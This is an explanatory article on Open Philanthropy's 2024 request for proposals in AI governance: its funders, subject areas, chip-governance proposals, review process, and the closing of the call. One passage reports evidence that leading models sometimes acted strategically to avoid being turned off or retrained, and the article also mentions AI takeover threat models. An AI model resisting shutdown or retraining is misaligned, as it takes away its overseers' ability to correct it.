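# Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals in AI governance and policy research

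## Who issued the call, and why in 2024?

In July 2024 Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco organisation that advises wealthy donors on where to give, published a request for proposals (RFP) in AI governance and policy. An RFP is a public invitation to apply for funding for stated kinds of work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* covered six subject areas and was open to anyone, whether in academia, nonprofits or industry, or working alone. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest (EOI). The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The archived page of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gives 25 January 2026 as the date the call closed.

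### The organisation and its donors

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna recalled in a conversation published by Stanford's philanthropy centre, PACS, that most people had advised the couple to focus on their passions, which "didn't get us very far". They set up a separate project, whose research other donors could also use, instead of hiring staff at Good Ventures.

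Open Philanthropy therefore mostly chooses grants that others pay for. Good Ventures has no full-time staff. In 2023 it paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, including $155 million for GiveWell's charities and related grants. An Open Philanthropy investigator works out a proposal with the potential grantee, then makes the case for it in writing to senior staff. If they approve, Open Philanthropy sends a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another funding partner, which carries out its own legal checks before paying. An applicant's chances depend almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which counted more than 3,500 formal recommendations since its founding, over 99.5% of which ended in a grant.

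Open Philanthropy is only partly independent of its main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz. They fund most of its grantmaking, cover its operating costs and sit on both governing boards, which Tuna chairs, according to its *Governance* page. A few months before the call, the organisation had about 110 staff and was giving more than $750 million a year, both roughly double the figures from two years earlier, according to its chief executive (Berger 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*).

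Donors other than Good Ventures provided a small but growing part of the funding, and they are the reason for the new name. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the change on 18 November 2025 and said it had directed over $100 million from these donors in 2024. Berger (2025) estimated in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that this was about 15% of all the money the organization raised or directed that year. The sum passed $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

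### AI governance and transformative AI

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's governance grantmaking, defined AI governance in a post called *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will influence how the development and use of AI affect society. The definition covers companies' practices as well as governments' laws. Open Philanthropy funds only work in this field that may improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI".

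That term goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used it for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed test. AI would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

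- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a surveillance or weapons technology.

The definition concerns a system's effects on the world, not whether it thinks like a person, so a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. In Muehlhauser's deliberately extreme example, a few narrow systems would meet the definition if they automated parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and so caused a large-scale nuclear war.

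In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, partly because "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. Karnofsky had estimated at least a 10% chance that AI on this scale would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. Muehlhauser acknowledged that this view was "very contentious".

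By 2024 the organisation was writing about catastrophic harm that could come "soon (e.g. in the next 15 years)". In the first footnote of the call, Open Philanthropy named three extreme risks, without claiming that the list was complete:

- Misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what people intend, permanently disempower humanity or drive it extinct.
- AI systems help people to develop extremely powerful biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or develop them on their own.
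- Technology accelerates so dramatically that it disrupts global institutions, the geopolitical balance of power or other parts of society, with effects that may be impossible to reverse.

The last of these risks could occur without a malicious user or a loss of control over any machine. It appears only in the footnote, while the call's opening paragraph gives misuse and loss of control as examples. Open Philanthropy said that scientists were still debating the nature and extent of all these risks.

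### Governance grants before the call

Muehlhauser's account of the earlier grants, written around the end of 2020, begins with a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union, which the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation later that year to help the successor states secure and dismantle the arsenal. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered the law only as an example of how governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, without arguing that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. He accepted that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance with as much impact as the work that led to the law.

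Looking for such grants in AI was difficult because of what he called sign uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase that risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare for dangerous systems.

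He worked through the cost of such doubt with an invented $1 million grant. Suppose it has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that a third of the cases in which nothing happened turn out to do harm on the same scale:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units.

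Each unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth half as much. A funder that backs long shots can tolerate many grants that fail harmlessly, but far fewer that backfire. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in some of the organisation's other areas, such as technical research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

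For this reason, the team directed money towards research on how AI might develop and which goals would help. It also funded advocacy for goals it already favoured, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are reliable. It helped build the field by funding scholarships, careers advice and GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford. It also funded training and advice for officials, for example through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran seminars on AI for congressional staff. Grantees did not have to share the funder's interest in transformative AI, and much of the work concerned more immediate questions.

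The older copy of Open Philanthropy's post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that had at least some governance purpose. Muehlhauser roughly estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to governance. Seventeen of the 37 were made in 2020 and only two in 2019. He attributed the variation in annual spending to how much staff time was free and which opportunities "happen to be available and discovered".

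Before the call, whether Open Philanthropy found a project depended heavily on whom its staff knew or looked for. It said on its application page that it expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking". It funded very few unsolicited proposals, had no formal process for them and might not answer enquiries. Good Ventures accepted no unsolicited requests. An investigation usually began with an hour's conversation, which spared grantees much paperwork but did little for people who could not get that conversation.

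The open call let those people apply by filling in a form, and Open Philanthropy said it planned to respond to every submission. The later stages worked much as before. A proposal that passed the early screening went to an investigator, who developed it with the applicant in the usual way. Open Philanthropy already ran programmes that solicited applications in other fields, but this was the governance team's first RFP, as Berger noted in his review of 2024.

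### The launch and the money behind it

Julian Hazell, a program associate on the governance team, announced the call on 17 July 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. His post, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, described a "new initiative" for which Open Philanthropy could not predict demand. Open Philanthropy meant to keep the form open indefinitely but warned that it might have to pause if staff could not keep up. The warning had some basis, since ten months earlier, in *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (2023), the organisation had advertised for new staff because its teams on catastrophic risks, including AI governance, "feel pinched".

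Successful applicants might receive money from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about opportunities. Open Philanthropy noted in the call's second footnote that each of these other donors gave far less to the issue than it did, that most were interested in only a narrow range of projects, and that as a group they did not act on most of the recommendations they received. The 99.5% success rate of formal recommendations therefore does not apply to them. Still, they would probably give more than $50 million to this kind of work in 2024, and Open Philanthropy told applicants that letting it share their materials would make funding substantially more likely.

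In the footnote, Open Philanthropy also estimated that philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risk from AI probably came to less than $200 million a year across the whole field. Climate mitigation received about $10 billion from philanthropy in 2022, a figure Open Philanthropy took from the ClimateWorks Foundation. On those numbers, climate received at least 50 times as much as AI risk, and the 20-odd smaller donors supplied more than a quarter of the AI money.

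Open Philanthropy cautioned, with good reason, that it was "hard to say how comparable those two figures are". The AI total counts money according to donors' motives, so it leaves out funding for AI policy from people worried about jobs or privacy. The climate total is for an earlier year and for a field with a much longer history of philanthropy. The comparison was also part of an appeal. In the same footnote, Open Philanthropy asked other philanthropists to get in touch, especially those looking to give $500,000 a year or more. The estimates are better evidence that the field was small than of how far it lagged behind climate. They also explain why Open Philanthropy warned applicants that some proposals its staff liked would go without funding.

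### The policy climate

Open Philanthropy did not explain in the call why it chose 2024, but events in 2023 had created an obvious demand for the work. GovAI (2023) reported that the heads of leading AI companies had signed a letter that year suggesting that future systems could threaten human survival. It wrote that governments and companies felt pressure to act, but that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply" and that they struggled to hire or train experts. GovAI had an interest in describing the problem this way, since it offered itself as part of the solution. But its description fits the call, which asked for work including policy proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out.

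In his March 2025 review of 2024, Berger found that policymakers had less appetite for AI safety than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing their systems. The US Senate's much-discussed forums on AI had produced no meaningful legislation. A well-organised and vocal lobby against safety regulation had appeared, and debate had grown more polarised. Berger admitted he had not foreseen opposition on this scale, and he wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overreaching. He thought the original version of the California bill had mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents.

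Much of this happened too late to have prompted the call. The California veto, for example, came in September 2024, two months after the launch. The setbacks matter more because they affected the conditions in which applicants had to work. Someone who proposed in July to draft legislation could expect a less favorable reception by the winter.

Meanwhile, the technology kept advancing. Berger cited emerging evidence that leading models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained, and statements from OpenAI and Anthropic that their models were close to being able to help design biological weapons. He left open whether Good Ventures should spend significantly faster in response. Just over a year later, Coefficient Giving said in a hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that it expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to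 AI in 2026. When Open Philanthropy opened the call, it thought all philanthropists together were giving at most a fifth of that amount to catastrophic AI risk.

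## What work did it ask for?

Open Philanthropy wanted work on six subjects: the technical side of AI governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international cooperation, law, and strategic analysis with threat modelling. It described each subject in a sentence or two and left applicants to choose their own questions. One project could cover several subjects. Exceptional work outside all six could also qualify if it helped reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

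### Technical AI governance

Many ideas for governing AI depend on measurements or controls that do not exist yet. To enforce a ban on releasing dangerous models, for instance, a regulator would need a reliable way to tell which models are dangerous. Technical AI governance covers the research and engineering that would make these ideas workable.

Open Philanthropy's examples included evaluations (tests of what a model can do), security standards for developers, and ways for companies to be open about their systems without revealing private data. They also included protecting a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission. An applicant might have proposed studying how well a short test of whether a model helps with biological weapons predicts how much help a determined user could get from it over several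 weeks.

Compute governance, another of the examples, means monitoring or controlling AI through the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run it. Software is easy to copy and hide, whereas advanced chips are physical goods whose supply chain lies within a few allied countries. Open Philanthropy's seven examples of research it could fund included *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report proposed building the means of enforcing rules into the chips themselves.

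### Rules built into chips

When CNAS wrote the report, the United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. CNAS argued that such controls had to be broad to be effective, which made American firms less competitive and could encourage other countries to build supply chains without them. The controls were also hard to enforce, and smugglers were already moving chips. If the hardware itself enforced the controls, officials might be able to allow more sales and block only particular users or uses.

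CNAS proposed two functions. The first, verification, lets a chip's user prove to another party how the chip was used, such as how much computation a training run took or which dataset went into it. It relies on a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of the chip whose reports outsiders can trust, so the user doesn't have to hand over sensitive data.

The second function is an operating licence. A security module on the chip checks for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews at intervals. The module blocks the chip if there is no valid key or if the firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) is out of date.

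Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 chips that each need a new key every month, and smugglers later move 100 of them into a country under export controls. Once the manufacturer finds out, it stops renewing the keys for those 100 chips, and within a month they no longer work. The plan fails if the manufacturer never learns of the diversion, or if the smugglers can forge a key or bypass the security module.

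Parts of this system already exist. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers do not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, as a smuggler or a foreign government would. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

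The level of security a government needs depends partly on whether inspectors can visit. If they can, it may be enough that tampering with the chip leaves a permanent mark. If they can't, the chip has to resist tampering, which is harder. CNAS therefore recommended introducing the system in stages, starting with firmware updates for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling. It also suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing chips, well before anyone relied on them in China.

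Later papers identify further problems to solve. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a firmware-based switch could have a single point of failure for a skilled physical attacker to target. It proposes instead building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each checking for authorisation separately. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could tamper with a chip before it leaves the factory, from design through to manufacture, and finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection.

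A government would also need to know who owns each chip and where it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that accurate location reporting could also help honest owners easily show that their chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer. In May 2025 eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. It would require chipmakers to include location verification before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

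People disagreed about whether chipmakers could do this. In March 2026 their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker and a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

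Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export auditors, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This suggests that location checks can work on a large scale with customers who cooperate, but they remain unproven against customers who are determined to cheat.

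Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Nearly three years after the CNAS report, Congress had still not passed the act, which covers only chip tracking, a small part of what CNAS had proposed.

### Government policy and company policy

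Under policy development, Open Philanthropy wanted people to turn general ideas, such as regulating large training runs, into proposals detailed enough for officials to enforce. It said that even policies that looked valuable "typically need more development and debate". It would also fund researchers who argued that a proposal was unworkable or unwise.

One possible subject was the US executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to report any training run above a set amount of computation. Researchers might have studied how to count the computation when a company trains a model in several stages or builds on another company's model. Without a clear rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by splitting up the work.

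The third subject area covered policies for frontier companies, which develop the most capable models. Companies could adopt these policies voluntarily, or governments could impose them. Examples included outside audits and procedures for reporting incidents. The area also included "red lines" for scaling up models and "if-then commitments", which Open Philanthropy mentioned without explaining.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a model reaches a particular level of danger. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a new model can guide someone with no scientific training through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The promise places little burden on the company unless the dangerous ability appears, so people who disagree about how soon that will happen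 can still agree on what to do when it does.

The wording of the condition that triggers a precaution matters a great deal, because a company loses money by admitting that its model has met it. The company therefore has a reason to choose lenient tests or interpret the results in its own favor. An applicant might have asked which test results should trigger the precaution and who outside the company should check them.

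### International agreements

A country may be reluctant to restrict its AI companies if it expects its rivals not to do the same. Open Philanthropy wanted research on how states could reach broad, effective agreements, and work to improve cooperation among the most important states. For example, researchers could study how a state might prove that its data centres are not training a forbidden model, without revealing military or commercial secrets.

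Secure chips could supply part of the proof. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discussed adding a processor to AI chips that could produce verifiable claims about what a chip has done and will do. They thought the technology's most distinctive advantages would be in international governance. CNAS had likewise argued that on-chip verification could make more kinds of agreement possible, including some quicker and more flexible than a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

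But the mechanisms that could support a treaty could also help one country deny chips to another. In July 2026, as Congress moved to add three measures aimed at China to the defence bill, Beijing denounced American chip controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government that first encounters on-chip controls as a limit on what it can buy may be slow to trust them as a neutral way to check compliance with a treaty.

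### Law and strategic analysis

Legal researchers could study what existing law allows, how to draft new rules, and who should pay when AI causes harm. Open Philanthropy specifically mentioned liability and antitrust. Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, might hinder safety agreements between companies. For example, an applicant could ask whether a court would treat an agreement between AI companies to delay a risky training run as an unlawful plan to limit competition.

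Operating licences for chips raise a legal question because someone would have the power to switch off hardware that a customer had paid for. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the draft Chip Security Act prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process and did not call for mandatory kill switches. The draft also put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

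The last subject area, strategic analysis and threat modelling, concerned which dangers to prepare for and how much time there is. A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy also wanted research on timelines (when transformative AI might arrive) and takeoff speeds (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it). It also mentioned reference class forecasting, a method that estimates how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened.

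The answers affect the other five areas. CNAS warned that the need for strong controls could become acute within several years if AI kept advancing as it had in 2022 and 2023. The secure chips it described might take up to four years to develop, and data centres would then have to install them. A forecaster could estimate the probability that AI capable of great harm will arrive before most chips in use have the new hardware. If that is likely, a funder might do better to support weaker measures that are ready sooner.

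### Four types of proposal

Open Philanthropy also required applicants to say which of four kinds of grant their work needed: research projects, training or mentorship programmes, general support for an existing organisation, or other projects.

Research could be technical work, policy reports, legal analysis or traditional academic papers. Besides *Secure, Governable Chips*, the examples included *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, on the branch of law that lets people claim damages for harm. Two others were a study of trends in the computing power used for machine learning and a plain explanation of the abilities that seem to emerge in large language models. The last fits a less obvious aim of the call, to make existing research easier to use.

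Open Philanthropy suggested testing a research idea by asking whether any of its most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. It preferred researchers to work at or with an established institution, such as a think tank or university lab, that could help them plan the project and share the findings, but independent researchers could also apply.

Training and mentorship grants were for programmes that prepared people for jobs in AI governance or taught those already in government and industry about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy named the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship, research fellowships at GovAI and an online course from BlueDot Impact. It also named the Wilson Center's Artificial Intelligence Lab, one of the programmes for officials it had supported before the call.

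General support is money that an organisation can spend on its own priorities. Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for it than for project grants and expected an organisation's plans to closely resemble its earlier successes. For example, a think tank with a good record on export controls that wanted to start a training school would have done better to request a project grant for the school. University departments and labs counted as organisations. Companies could not receive general support, and Open Philanthropy expected to give them project grants only rarely.

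The category of other projects covered useful work that did not fit elsewhere, such as conferences, a database of AI incidents, a website that tracks companies' safety promises, and bug bounties, which pay people to report security flaws. Open Philanthropy warned that proposals in this category were less likely to succeed by default.

### What the call excluded

Open Philanthropy mainly excluded AI governance work that wasn't likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risk. A study of unfair hiring software, for example, would not have qualified on that subject alone. It also excluded proposals that better suited another of its AI programmes.

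Open Philanthropy discouraged applicants from founding organisations with broad or multiple aims, because it thought a new group should learn to do one thing well before expanding. A new organisation with one clearly defined project could still apply. Someone proposing an incident database therefore had a better chance than someone proposing a general institute for AI policy.

Open Philanthropy told applicants that knowing the outlook behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances. Its reading list for them included *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. But it expected many strong applicants to hold views that "differ significantly" from those of most of its AI staff, who disagreed among themselves on many points.

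The two statements are compatible, but they allow only some kinds of disagreement. An applicant could argue that AI takeover was unlikely, or that a policy the funder favoured would backfire. An applicant who thought catastrophic risk was a distraction from more pressing problems had little to apply for. In a later version of the call, Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, also welcomed proposals "from across the political spectrum" and described AI governance as a bipartisan issue.

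### The capacity-building call

Four weeks after the governance call opened, Open Philanthropy advertised a second one, for projects that would bring people into work on AI risk and support those already doing it. Rose and Bergal, two members of its capacity-building team, announced the call on the discussion site LessWrong on 14 August 2024, in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The new call and a separate programme on global catastrophic risk and effective altruism together replaced a 2021 call for outreach projects.

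The new call covered more fields than the governance call, including technical alignment research, information security and the economics of AI. Individuals and organisations could apply for part-time or full-time projects. Open Philanthropy was interested in training programmes, events, local and online groups, and books, films and podcasts that would improve public discussion of transformative AI. Its hypothetical examples included a retreat for law students, a reading group for engineers in New York and a documentary series about whether powerful AI systems might scheme against people. Open Philanthropy expected to make most decisions within eight weeks.

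The two calls overlapped considerably. Both offered money for fellowships, courses, events and publications, and both named BlueDot's courses as an example. Open Philanthropy preferred applicants to use the governance call when a proposal fitted both. The capacity-building team said training in compute governance might be relatively neglected, although under that preference many applicants proposing it should have applied to the governance team.

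The capacity-building call was not primarily for direct work, such as research on AI itself. A university lab was unlikely to get general funding for its research from it, but might get money for a workshop or a mentorship scheme. In practice, the choice between programmes worked like this:

- A fellowship that trained people for jobs in AI policy qualified under both calls and belonged in the governance call. A fellowship in technical alignment research belonged in the capacity-building call.
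- A research paper on AI governance belonged in the governance call. A paper on how to make AI systems safer by technical means belonged in neither, and its author could look instead to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which followed in 2025.
- A student who wanted money for a degree or an unpaid internship belonged in a third programme, for career development and transition funding. The governance call sent individuals there for independent study and career changes too.

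The capacity-building team said the line between building a field and working in it "can be fuzzy", and encouraged people to apply if they were unsure. It might forward applications that better fit another team's programme, and tell the applicants.

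## How were proposals judged, and why did the call close?

Open Philanthropy intended to fund, or recommend to other donors, every application to the governance call that met its general standard for the programme, so in principle applicants were not competing with one another. Within three months it had more strong applications than its staff could investigate, and it began to reject some that it would have pursued earlier.

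### From a one-hour form to an investigation

Suppose a think tank wants $400,000 a year for two years to study how to verify the location of AI chips, and one of its researchers fills in the expression of interest (EOI) form. Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants who already had a plan spend no more than an hour on the form. It aimed to reply within three weeks and expected most applicants to hear within one.

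If the reply was favourable, the think tank would write a full proposal, which took two to six hours. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within another three weeks whether to investigate the grant. In total, the think tank would spend three to seven hours on forms and, if Open Philanthropy met its targets, wait at most six weeks for replies. Open Philanthropy gave no time limit for the investigation that followed.

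The investigator talked to the applicant and to other people who knew the work, and asked for documents. Open Philanthropy looked more deeply into larger grants and those that would need more of its staff's attention. The proposal could also change a good deal at this stage. Hazell (2026), who spent two and a half years on the governance team, wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that he could suggest a larger budget for one part of a project and a smaller one for another, or make the second half of a grant depend on milestones. For the think tank, the second $400,000 might depend on testing a location check on real chips by the end of the first year.

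### The six criteria

At the EOI stage, Open Philanthropy looked mainly at theory of change (how the work would lead to the intended result), track record and strategic judgment. The think tank might argue that reliable location checks would expose smuggling, and that governments could then enforce limits on who obtains the most powerful chips. Those limits would make it harder for reckless or hostile groups to build dangerous systems. An investigator could question any of these steps. For instance, if a banned customer can rent computing power from a foreign data centre, knowing where the chips are does not reveal who is using them.

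When assessing track record, Open Philanthropy considered signs of promise as well as past achievements. A think tank that had already published a good study of chip smuggling, for example, would have an advantage. A team without such a record could still apply with an especially promising and well-defined project, and naming advisers who knew the subject helped.

Strategic judgment meant making sound decisions under uncertainty or time pressure, being open about one's reasoning, and giving more weight to larger effects. The think tank could show it by focusing on the chips that matter most for training powerful models and by stating how confident it was in each step of its argument.

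The full review went further into these questions and added project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to identify the serious risks rather than list every possible one, and did not expect any project to be risk-free. A detailed report on the weaknesses of location checks could help smugglers, so the think tank would need to say what it would leave unpublished. Muehlhauser's older worry about grants that backfire applied most directly at this stage.

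In judging cost-effectiveness, Open Philanthropy considered a project's burden on other people as well as its budget. If a study needed 20 engineers at chip companies to give up a week each, those 20 weeks counted against it. Open Philanthropy assessed each application as a whole and published no weights or scores, so an outsider can't tell how far an excellent track record could make up for a doubtful theory of change.

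### How much money, and for whom?

Open Philanthropy usually preferred a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. The think tank's request for $800,000 in total was well within this range. If the project went well, Open Philanthropy might renew the grant on a larger scale, or add money before the first period ended. It set no fixed maximum.

Open Philanthropy wanted other funders to handle projects below $200,000 a year, so a request for $120,000 to pay one researcher for a year would have been too small. It named five funders with an interest in some of the same topics: the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund, Founders Pledge, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Applicants could come back if other funders had rejected them. This arrangement saved staff time, since even a small grant needs someone to investigate it,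 but it made the process longer for individuals and small groups.

The think tank would have faced a harder test if it had asked for the same sum as general support, because the investigator would have had to judge the whole organisation instead of one project. Open Philanthropy looked for up-to-date financial records, adequate reserves and a history of finishing projects on time and within budget. It could give general support only to US charities, their foreign equivalents and American "social welfare" organisations, which are nonprofits with more freedom to lobby.

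### The raised bar of October 2024

On 16 October 2024, 13 weeks after the launch, Open Philanthropy announced that the number of applications had "overwhelmed our staff capacity". It kept the call open but raised the standard for both EOIs and full proposals. It said it would now reject some applications it would previously have advanced, although staff still reviewed every submission.

The change made the call more like a competition, because an application now had to be worth more of an investigator's time than others in the queue. It also made rejections harder to interpret, since Open Philanthropy gave no feedback on most EOIs and applicants usually couldn't tell whether their idea was weak or the staff were busy. Hazell recalled regularly seeing proposals that were plausibly good enough "either get rejected outright or sit in the queue longer than they should have", which he thought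 was mainly due to a lack of grantmakers. He was urging people to become grantmakers when he wrote this, but his account agrees with what Open Philanthropy had said in 2024, when it wasn't making that appeal.

### Why the call closed

The call stayed open under the higher standard for another 15 months. Applicants had some warning that it would close, because Coefficient Giving's entry on an effective altruism opportunities board listed 25 January 2026 as a coming deadline. That day, Coefficient Giving said it was closing the call because it wanted staff to spend more time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". It said it was pleased with the applications it had funded and expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026. It thought it would probably open more governance calls but had not decided when.

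Muehlhauser explained the closure more fully in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 May 2026 under the username "lukeprog". He described three sources of grants: proposals that arrive through open calls or otherwise, renewals for existing grantees, and new organisations that the funder helps to create. To create one, staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the project start quickly. His team had moved towards creating organisations as it came to expect transformative AI sooner, because many important gaps had drawn no good applications. Examples included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. He said the team had to close the call to make the shift, but would rather have had enough staff to do both.

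Muehlhauser called this work "active grantmaking", as opposed to "opportunistic grantmaking", which means responding to incoming applications. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigator has 40 weeks a year for grants. At two weeks each, she could investigate 20 applications like the think tank's, worth $16 million in total. If creating an organisation takes 20 weeks and each one starts with $3 million, she could create two and grant only $6 million. Creating them would be the better use of her time only if the two organisations do more good than the 20 projects, or can later make good use of much more money.

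In his March 2026 annual letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that many of its best grants had required staff to recruit a founder or practically incubate an organisation before there was anything to fund. But he also warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. An open call partly guards against this because applicants can propose work that staff have not thought of.

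Closing the call could also have made Coefficient Giving rely more on people its staff already knew, as it had before 2024. Muehlhauser said that much of the team's success in creating organisations had come from founders outside its immediate networks. He did not name them or say how many there were.

### Was staff time really the limit?

Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

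Four days later the blogger Scott Alexander questioned this in the comments. He named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to SFF, which hires people for a month or two to investigate grants and then gives millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander, who had sometimes done this work himself, argued that either SFF's quick method works and Coefficient Giving could use it too, or good grantmaking is much harder than that, in which case SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

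Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
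- It is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant that staff have no time to investigate.

He added that his team would probably use most of the staff time it gained from the hiring round for strategy and active grantmaking, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, almost entirely responded to applications.

The reply answers part of the objection. If SFF accepts a lower expected return, it can do good with grants that Coefficient Giving would rightly turn down. But a quicker process could reduce delays in reassessments and renewals, and without details of the five groups, outsiders can't tell which reasons applied to them. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the previous year. Even if each of the five could use $10 million more, the $50 million total would be about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI in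 2026.

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 on making grants, or 28 for each grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 worked for AI companies or governments and needed no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity as "cb", replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the more relevant number was how many people *could* work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was not persuaded and argued that if there was plenty of money and too few projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and start projects themselves.

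The disagreement is largely about how much a careful investigation improves a grant. A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

### The technical safety call

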